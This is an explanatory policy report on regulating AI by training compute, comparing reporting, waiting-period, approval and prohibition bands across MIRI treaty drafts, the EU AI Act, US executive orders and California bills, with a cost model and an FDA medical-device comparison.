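# Reporting Bands for AI Training: Setting the Limits Between Unregulated, Reported and Prohibited Runs

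## How a three-band training regime works

A three-band training regime is a proposed way to regulate artificial intelligence by the amount of computation used to train a model. Below a lower limit, developers can train models without telling anyone. Between that limit and an upper one, they must report each training run to a public authority. Above the upper limit, training is illegal. The regime's designers must set both limits and decide whether developers can start a run in the middle band as soon as they have reported it or must wait for a response.

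No government operates the full three-band scheme. Most existing laws require reports on runs above a single threshold but don't prohibit any runs. Most of the drafts that include a ban are treaty proposals.

### Measuring a training run

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. A computer passes an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with the next example, billions or trillions of times. A training run is one such process, whether it builds a new model or alters an existing one.

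Developers usually train models in two stages, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the first, pre-training, the model learns from a huge and varied set of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. In post-training, developers adapt the base model for use, for example by training it further on a narrow set of examples, such as radiological images (fine-tuning), or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

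The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the computation used in training to the distance a car has travelled; in this comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need about a year to reach 10^22 FLOP.

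To convert FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the size of the run by the speed a chip achieves in practice, which gives chip-hours, and multiply by the hourly rent. They assume that the chip has the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second), that pre-training uses 15 to 35% of that peak, and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The costs below apply those ranges to each size. Most of the model sizes are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training.

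| Size of run | A landmark near that size | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Models in the GPT-3 family begin to do arithmetic, at about 2 × 10^22 | $12,000–56,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3, roughly | $120,000–560,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V2 | $1.2–5.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Inflection-2; GPT-4 used about twice as much | $12–56 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 | $120–560 million |
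| 10^27 FLOP | No confirmed model | $1.2–5.6 billion |

These costs are good to an order of magnitude and no better. Heim and Koessler put a 10^25 run at $7 million, below the bottom of the range here, but their figure works only if the chips sustain about 70% of their peak speed. At the top of the scale, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 would occupy at least 200,000 chips, according to an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

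### One run under four duties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, explains one example of these limits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. In that example, the middle band extends from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, so the largest training run in the band uses a hundred times as much compute as the smallest.

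For example, a hypothetical small company wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run would use about 10^23 FLOP, which is in the middle of the band. On 150 H100s working at a quarter of their peak speed, it would take about a month and cost roughly $250,000. The company hopes to begin on 1 March.

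Under reporting only, the developer sends the authority a description of the run and begins on 1 March whether or not it gets a reply. The authority's silence has no legal effect, and its officials do not have to read the report. If an official reads it on 15 March and finds something alarming, the report alone gives that official no power over the run. Stopping the run requires a pause order, an instruction to halt training already under way, which the legislature may not have provided for. Without a pause order, the developer can finish training the model by the start of April.

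A waiting period delays the start of a run but barely changes the paperwork. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty, a developer's government reports the run before it starts, and 30 days without a response count as approval. If the report is filed on 1 March, the company can begin on 31 March. An office too overworked to respond in time lets the run through by default. To start on 1 March instead, the company can have the report filed at the end of January, provided it already knows then what it will train. However, the authority can extend the 30 days by giving notice, as often as it likes, subject only to an appeal against excessive delay. An authority that did this routinely would in effect be running an approval system.

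Under prior approval, a company cannot start a training run until it receives permission. Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the trainer submits code, data and a FLOP estimate, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both consent. If either side is slow to decide, the run is delayed and the company bears the cost. After approval, the treaty's technical body monitors the run, may ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model), and can pause training if it objects to what it finds.

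This run would be prohibited only if the upper limit were lower, say 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Neither a report nor the authority's silence would then make it lawful. The company could halve the run, abandon it or seek an exemption, which under *Article IV* takes a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council. The authority's work would also shift from reviewing reports to finding people who never filed one. MIRI's draft also sets a separate, lower prohibition threshold for post-training, at 10^23 FLOP. If the company used its compute budget to improve somebody else's large model instead of building a small one, it would be right at that threshold.

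### Why computation is the trigger

Regulators care about danger, so a limit on dangerous capabilities would be the natural rule, as MIRI concedes. But developers can learn a model's capabilities only after training it, whereas they can calculate the computation beforehand. The imagined company could work out its 10^23 from two numbers in its plan, and any developer about to rent thousands of chips has already done this calculation for its budget.

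Outsiders can also check how much computation a training run used. A cloud provider can estimate it from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. Computation tracks cost, so a limit set at the right level exempts university groups and small firms without the law having to define either. The measure is fairly hard to game because a developer who cuts computation to stay under a limit, while using the same method, ends up with a weaker model.

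That last point depends on computation tracking capability, and the case for this is weaker. Researchers have found that a model's "loss", the amount of error in its predictions, falls smoothly as the computation spent on pre-training grows, a relationship known as a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on arithmetic, then improved abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Risk tracks computation even less closely, since it also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler write that computation correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and they call computation a very crude proxy for risk.

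Training compute has become a cruder measure of capability since 2024. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation. Reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of the budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as budgets grew. Commercial models are far larger, so the percentages may not carry over. Even so, pre-training loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict best, leaves out much of what makes a current model capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to solve science problems and write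 code.

Developers can also use computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra computation. These figures are illustrative and don't give a general conversion rate, but a limit on training computation would miss such a shift completely.

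Better methods and data further weaken the link between compute and capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, though its largest models may exceed that. xAI's Grok-3 had already used more than four times as much by February 2025, yet few would now call it stronger than Anthropic's models. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail.

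### A first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism but argue that it bears more on what a threshold should do than on whether to have one. They think a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, while burdensome and irreversible ones should wait for a better measure. Computation is easy to measure but crude, so it should serve as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests and a risk assessment should then determine which safeguards apply. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions based on computation alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also hold that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

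Regulators already use size thresholds this way in other fields. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose. An audience that large makes a platform worth examining, even if the platform is not harmful.

This argument fits a reporting band very well, because a developer whose run turns out to be harmless has lost only some time on paperwork. It fits the upper limit badly, because a ban is about as burdensome and final as a duty gets, and in a three-band regime it rests on the FLOP count alone. MIRI answers that testing may come too late, since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. The two positions therefore divide over whether it is safe enough to train first and test afterwards. People who think it is will want to use computation to select models and tests to judge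 them, while people who disagree need a number fixed in advance, however crude, and FLOP is the best measure available. MIRI calls its own limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much computation and the methods available when the agreement begins.

### What a wide band buys and what it risks

MIRI describes the aim as letting the world have the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising catastrophic risk. Setting the limit too low means losing useful models, while setting it too high could be disastrous. Oversight can also slow training runs, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes sparing low-risk runs from unnecessary oversight and delay as a main advantage of thresholds.

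Lowering the bottom edge of the reporting band sharply increases the number of runs it covers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP, while its separate list of models above 10^25 had 33. Even these counts understate the number of reports, since developers also train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and some experiments in the remainder may be large enough to need reports. A wide band is workable if the authority only receives reports, because it can keep several hundred of them in a database. If it has to approve each run, it faces several hundred investigations, with chips sitting idle while it decides.

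The drawback of requiring only a report is that the authority has fewer chances to intervene. It has at most the length of the run to read the file, understand it and issue a pause order, if it has that power. The imagined company's run takes a month, but a richer developer with 1,500 chips could finish the same run in about three days.

Raising the upper edge involves the same trade-off, with more at stake on both sides. At 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's ban would prohibit training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^25 and runs below it only had to be reported, developers could train as many models of that size as they liked. But if better methods made 5 × 10^24 FLOP enough to train a dangerous model, someone could train one legally, and the only safeguard would be that an official might read the report in time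 to act.

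## What existing laws and treaty drafts require in the middle band

Most drafts of a ban on large training runs would require developers to get some form of consent before starting a run in the middle band, so that oversight doesn't depend on an official reading a report in time. Legislators have mostly required only reports and published information, without banning larger runs.

The oldest draft is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). MIRI has produced two. The first was a treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, September 2025). Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworked it into an agreement led by the United States and China. Two other proposals set both limits a thousand times higher than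 MIRI's. They are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others at the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which gives its figures in the *Appendixes*.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a ceiling on training with no middle band. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the numbers for that proposal and for *A Narrow Path*. The newest text is SB 27, a California bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes its terms.

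| Text | Lower edge (FLOP) | Upper edge (FLOP) | Duty in between, or above the lower edge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap treaty (2023) | 10^21 | 10^24 | Show that safeguards are in place | Draft |
| MIRI treaty (September 2025) | 10^22 | 10^24 | Report and wait 30 days; silence is consent | Draft |
| MIRI agreement (November 2025) | 10^22 | 10^24 | Get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Draft |
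| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^25 | 10^27 | Get a licence | Proposal |
| Aguirre's scheme (2025) | 10^25 | 10^27 | Register the run; large clusters need regular permission to compute | Proposal |
| Chip-based pause (2025) | None | 10^25, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | None | Proposal |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
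| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce its risks | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Publish safety information; report incidents | In force |
| California SB 27 | 10^25, for developers spending over $1 billion | None | Limit the share of computation used for research; publish reports | Bill |

The two groups of texts barely overlap. A training run just large enough to require notifying the European Commission is already ten times the size at which MIRI's ban begins. A run at the bottom of MIRI's middle band costs roughly as much as a car, while one at the EU's notification threshold costs $12 million or more. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any known run so far, since the largest used about half that.

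### MIRI's change from silence to signatures

MIRI's September treaty is closer to plain reporting than its November agreement, but it still requires much more than a notice. In addition to the 30-day wait, a government must hand over all the training code and give staff of a new international agency supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training.

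If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause, and the order can cover a whole class of runs. An alarming result at one company could therefore halt similar work at other companies that have followed every rule.

The November agreement keeps the monitoring, the power to pause, and the band's upper and lower limits, but replaces the 30-day period with a requirement for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. It also lets either side demand changes to the run, and drops the clause on appealing against delay.

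The agreement also limits runs in the middle band to a whitelist of approved AI techniques, and inspectors check for anything else. A company that invents a more efficient training method can't use it until the coalition's technical body adds it to the list, even if the model would be harmless. Scher and colleagues want to stop research that makes dangerous models cheaper to build, and they treat an unfamiliar method in training code as evidence that such research has occurred. Under the September rule, an overworked agency could have let that code through without reading it.

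MIRI's team described the broader change in general terms, as a move away from a highly centralised international authority and towards a body that helps states coordinate, with the United States and China doing most of the checking themselves. Scher and colleagues add that parallel checks let each power satisfy itself that the other is complying while giving up as little autonomy as possible. Neither explanation mentions the approval rule, but the rule follows fairly naturally, because two governments that trust neither each other nor an international secretariat will both want the power to refuse approval.

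The same distrust shapes the rules on voting and secrecy. In the September treaty, an executive council decides most matters by majority vote, but exemptions from the training limits need two-thirds. In the November agreement, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions, including exemptions. The September agency keeps what it learns about a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation, while the November body shares such information with both governments. Inspectors can't take data or storage devices out of the building, but a company worried about commercial secrets would still have reason to prefer the September text.

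The new rule in the agreement's article on training requires written approval, but the commentary printed with it defends "requiring reporting but not approval" in the middle band. The stated reason is that reporting alone lets people gain some of the benefits of training models at sizes that now look safe, while keeping the ability to prevent larger and possibly dangerous ones. Another version of the agreement keeps the approval rule but omits the sentence defending reporting alone. That sentence therefore appears to be left over from the September treaty, which it describes somewhat better, although neither version comments on the difference.

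That other version also replaces most of the numbers with names, calling the lower limit the Monitored Threshold and the upper one the Strict Threshold. This slightly widens the duty to report and seek approval, which now covers every run above the Monitored Threshold, with no upper limit. A developer with an exemption to train above the Strict Threshold would therefore need the inspectors' approval as well.

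Both MIRI texts ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, so the middle band for post-training covers only 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. The agreement defines post-training to include any further training of a model that existed before it took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall them, but could not lawfully make large changes to them.

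### Safeguards, licences and a ceiling in the chips

The 2023 treaty would have been harsher on existing models, because it bans possessing and using models above its upper limit, the Moratorium Threshold, as well as developing them. GPT-4, at about twenty times that limit, would have had to be switched off.

Anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP "must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards". Miotti gives examples: information security, risk assessments that estimate probabilities, predictions of dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits. The treaty doesn't specify when the developer must show this, or to whom, and it leaves the details to each country. One government could set up a licensing office and another could accept an annual filing, and both would arguably comply. The requirement covers even inexpensive runs, since a run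 of 10^21 FLOP costs between about $1,200 and $5,600 at the chip prices used earlier. It also applies to users, so a shop that answered customers' questions with a model the size of GPT-3 would be in the middle band.

By 2025 Miotti had raised both limits of the middle band. *A Narrow Path* sets the lower limit ten thousand times higher than the 2023 treaty did, and the upper limit, above which runs are banned, a thousand times higher. It also makes the duty within the band more definite by requiring developers to get a licence.

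ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments, explains how such licensing would work. To train a model above 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous. Data centres and cloud providers would need a separate licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100 H100s, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, and would be granted automatically if the application doesn't significantly add to the model's capabilities.

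The bans in that brief are based on capabilities and behaviour, regardless of a model's size. They cover AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can escape the environment assigned to them. A developer of models below 10^25 FLOP would therefore have no paperwork but could still break the law. The regulator could revoke licences, delete models and pursue criminal charges.

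According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* also prohibits computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, about the peak of 10,000 H100s. If this limit applies to a single cluster, it would keep developers who want to finish a run quickly well below the official ban at 10^27 FLOP. Even at full speed, a cluster at the limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In a 100-day run at 35% of its peak, it would reach only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, near the bottom of the licensed band.

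Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build the limit into the hardware. Their "pause button" would combine caps on how much computation chips can perform, licences that chips need to keep working, and tracking of chips from factory to data centre, so that a forbidden run would be technically infeasible as well as illegal. It is less clear than the table suggests that their ceiling is 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. But the earlier paper, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and describes crossing it as a cause for "higher scrutiny". If crossing it brings only scrutiny, 10^25 FLOP would be the lower edge of the middle band rather than the upper one.

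Some proposals grade oversight without banning training runs above a fixed size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a single threshold, above which independent audits would cover the model, the developer's information security and its management. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed model legislation to Congress that sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and required permits for the more worrying ones.

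### Laws that require reports

The United States had something close to a reporting band for about 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about planned and current training of models above 10^26 FLOP. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies didn't have to wait for a reply, and the order gave officials no power to stop a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

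The order's second trigger was based on hardware. The owner of a cluster had to report it if its machines sat in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak of 100,000 H100s. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, warns that developers could avoid some of these requirements by training a model across several sites. But its claim that the 10^26 trigger applied only to models trained on such a cluster is too broad. The clause it cites dealt with foreign customers of American cloud providers. The rule for domestic developers had no such condition, so splitting a run between data centres would not have excused a company from reporting it.

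The EU AI Act has the strongest duties now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since developers plan their computation in advance, many will have to notify the Commission during training or even before it starts, but they can proceed without waiting for a reply.

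Besides giving notice, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks despite its size, but the duties stay in place unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, which gives it considerable leverage over a company that wants European customers but much less over one that trains a model for its own use.

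Below 10^25 FLOP, the EU has a lighter tier. Commission guidance from July 2025 uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for counting a model that can generate text, images or video as general-purpose. Developers of such models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other things, but the Act doesn't require them to notify anyone about a run.

California's legislature passed the state's first attempt at a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan and the means to shut a model down before they began training a very large model. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires less before training. It covers models above 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning, and puts its heavier duties on developers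 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

California's SB 53 does not require companies to notify the state when they start a training run. The state learns which companies build very large models and how they say they manage the danger, but officials would have to ask which models are currently being trained. Like SB 53, laws in New York and Illinois require reports but do not ban any training run because of its size. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

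Federal policy in 2026 has moved towards controlling the release of models. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It instructs national security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities and to design a process through which developers can voluntarily submit unreleased models. Within weeks, according to Reddy, the government had used this process to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result the equivalent of licensing, because officials influence who gets early access and when the public gets access. The order's process applies to models based on what they can do once finished, and developers don't need permission to train them.

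### Bills that would add approval or slow research

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three larger schemes, none of which is law. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the decision would come after training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

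California's SB 27 also tries to control pace, without approving or banning particular runs. It applies to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of their computation that they can devote to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents as researchers. They would also have to wait after a model's last update before using it to automate their own AI research. During the wait, they could still train the model further, test it and sell access to it. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

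Unlike a cap on the size of a run, a cap on the share of computation spent on research allows larger runs as a company adds chips. If the company doubles its stock of chips, it doubles the computation it can lawfully spend on research. SB 27 could therefore slow a developer down on the day it took effect without permanently ruling out any size of model. From July 2027, a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum of computation for safety work.

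SB 27 would also require reports, but they would describe companies rather than training runs. Developers would publish what their frontier models can do, how they divide their computation between uses, and what their employees say in surveys, including how much AI speeds up their work. Independent checks of these reports would start in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Penalties could reach $1 million a day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is also still blank. Only the state's attorney general could bring a case.

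Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but their main worry is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP from both the cap and the wait. They think better methods probably already let a newly trained small model outperform the older, larger models that the wait would permit, so a company could do its research with small models and lose little. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Even with that change, they call a gain of about a year quite optimistic.

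### The closest matches to reporting with a ban

None of these texts clearly combines a reporting-only requirement for some runs with a ban on larger ones. Aguirre's scheme comes closest. Its example of a national regime requires American companies to register every run above 10^25 FLOP in a government database and bans runs above 10^27 FLOP. On paper, a developer whose run falls between those limits can proceed once it has registered the run.

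Keep the Future Human also requires clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s at their peak, to get regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor receives data on what the hardware is doing, along with requests for more computation. A slightly smaller cluster running at 35% of peak speed would take about 11 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so almost anyone with a run to register would use a larger one and need the governor's permission as well. Keep the Future Human doesn't specify who would run the governor. The regime is still close to reporting only if the chips' owner runs it, but in effect requires approval if a public agency runs it and can refuse for any reason.

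Aguirre also proposes a second set of rules based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model strong in two of these would need only registration before training, but one strong in all three would first need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan. Today's best agents, which can carry out long tasks across many subjects, are plausibly strong in all three. So the companies most likely to train between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP would probably need approval anyway.

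Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements and found that four name thresholds. Of those four, MIRI's agreement, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's scheme have both a regulated level and a prohibited one. Koopmanschap and Barten list all three among the proposals that require an authority's approval before training. Their short labels for the middle bands are less reliable. They describe MIRI's as monitoring, although it requires two governments' written consent, and Aguirre's as licensing, although the rule at 10^25 is registration.

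Requiring reports but not approval beneath a ban is probably so rare for a practical reason. Somebody has to make sure that a run declared at 9 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't pass 10^24, and the easiest time to check the plan is before the run starts. A law without a ban has no such limit to enforce. But MIRI gives another purpose for its middle band, to keep the authority informed about how quickly training methods are improving, and a report would serve that purpose about as well as an approval. The only explicit defence of reporting without approval beneath a ban in any of these drafts is the sentence that appears in just one of the two versions of MIRI's agreement.

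## Choosing between reporting, a waiting period and approval

MIRI's sentence defending reporting alone gives a reason for the lighter duty but no way to weigh it against approval. The choice depends on how likely a run is to produce something dangerous, how much damage would follow, and how much of that damage each duty would prevent. Nobody has good numbers for any of these, but a simple cost model is still useful because it shows what people must disagree about when one wants a report and another wants a ban.

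### A cost model for one run

Let p be the chance that a run produces a dangerous model, and H the harm that the model would do, in dollars. With no rule, the expected harm is p × H. Let e_r be the chance that a reporting rule prevents the harm, and e_a the chance that an approval rule does. Both figures allow for developers who never file or who shrink their runs to avoid the rule.

Reporting is better than no rule when the expected harm it prevents, p × e_r × H, exceeds the combined cost of the report to the developer and the authority. Approval is better than reporting when the extra harm it prevents, p × (e_a − e_r) × H, exceeds its added cost, which includes officials' time, the delay, and the good runs that officials refuse by mistake. Prohibition is better than approval when the harm that approval fails to prevent, p × (1 − e_a) × H, exceeds the run's remaining net benefit, meaning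 its value to everyone after all its costs.

The following figures are invented to show how the model works. A dangerous AI model would do $100 billion of damage. Reporting would prevent it 30% of the time and approval 60% of the time. The run's remaining net benefit is $50 million. A report costs $60,000, and approval adds another $3 million, of which $1 million is the expected loss from a 2% chance of wrongly refusing the run. The table gives the value of p at which each duty becomes better than the one before it, for that level of harm and for one a thousand times larger.

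| Switch | p if H is $100 billion | p if H is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| From no rule to reporting | 0.000002 (2 in a million) | 2 in a billion |
| From reporting to approval | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 10 million |
| From approval to prohibition | 0.00125 (1 in 800) | 1 in 800,000 |

Because p and H appear only as a product, a thousandfold increase in H divides every switching point by a thousand. Suppose two people agree that a particular run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous model. One thinks the damage would be $100 billion, so the expected harm is $1 million. A report would remove $300,000 of that for $60,000, while approval would remove another $300,000 for $3 million, so this person wants only a report. The other thinks the damage would be $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The expected harm is then $1 billion, and approval would leave $400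 million of it in place. The run is worth only $50 million, so this person wants a ban. They disagree about the size of the damage, so arguing about paperwork and inspectors would not settle the matter.

In terms of expected harm, the same switching points are $200,000 for reporting, $10 million for approval and $125 million for prohibition. Reporting alone is the best choice across a fiftyfold range, and approval across a roughly twelvefold range. Opinions about AI differ by far more than that. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are very sure that AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, is very sure that the idea is ridiculous.

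The model also shows what a person has to believe to hold a given position. MIRI's researchers think a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so their H is well above $100 trillion. Yet their agreement allows runs in the middle band if two governments approve. On the invented figures, allowing these runs is sensible only if fewer than one in 800,000 would be dangerous.

The model includes only the harm prevented on the run in question, but officials also learn from reports on harmless runs. Hadfield sees this as the main reason to have a registry, since governments know little about advanced models beyond what companies choose to tell them. Under her proposal, developers would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran and what they know about the model's risks. They wouldn't have to pass any test or meet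 any standard. When she and two co-authors first proposed this in 2023, they set the threshold just above GPT-4 because the government's knowledge ended there, without claiming that danger began at that point.

If the lessons from an ordinary report were worth $50,000, the report's net cost would be $10,000, and reporting would be better than no rule at a sixth of the expected harm otherwise needed to justify it. But an application for approval contains much the same information, so the value of these lessons doesn't help in choosing between reporting and approval.

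### When a waiting period is worth its cost

A waiting period gives officials time to choose which runs to examine more closely. If, again using invented figures, every developer waits 30 days and officials put one run in twenty through the full $3 million examination, the examinations add an average of $150,000 per run. The delay might add another $300,000. The small company imagined earlier would lose about $250,000 if it kept its 150 chips idle for a month, though a developer that files early loses much less.

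If the officials choose well enough to get half of approval's extra protection, the waiting period is the best of the available duties when the expected harm is between $3 million and $17 million. Reporting is better than waiting below that range, and approval for every run is better above it.

If the officials choose at random, they examine only one dangerous run in twenty. The waiting period would then justify its cost only if the expected harm reached $30 million, and at that level requiring approval for every run is already the better choice. So a waiting period, however long, depends on reports that contain enough information to tell a worrying run from an ordinary one, and on readers who can do so.

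### Lighter review of medical devices

The values of e_r and e_a for AI are unknown, but other regulators have moved products between similar duties, and economists have measured the effects on one large group of those products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts types of medical device into three classes. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. A Class II device usually needs clearance as "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and a Class III device generally needs approval supported by clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms in which the Class II route cost an average of $24 million, with a delay of ten months, and the Class III route an average of $75 million.

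Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move, before and after each change. The FDA moved twelve types, including soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, which made approval less demanding but still required it. Patents and new device submissions rose by 140 to 315%. The number of firms entering with their first device rose by 600%, though from a base of about one firm per device type every ten years. Submissions from the firms with the least experience of FDA review rose by roughly 850%, against 50% for the most experienced, which suggests that the heavier procedure had mostly kept out newcomers. Serious injuries showed no consistent change, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations.

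The moves from Class II to Class I come closer to replacing approval with registration. After these moves, entry by new firms rose by 72%, the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and device-related hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71%. Taken at face value, these results mean that e_a was no higher than e_r and may have been lower, so the approval step kept firms out and raised prices without preventing any harm.

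Rogers gives two reasons why safety might improve when review is removed. The first is liability. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court, and without it a dangerous product could cost them more. In support of this, large firms, which have assets for a court to seize, improved safety more than small ones, and safety didn't change when the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had no such defence to lose. The second reason is the age of the device type. Reclassification tended to raise the share of serious events among newer types and lower it among older ones. The effect changed direction at about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to II and 63 years for moves from II to I.

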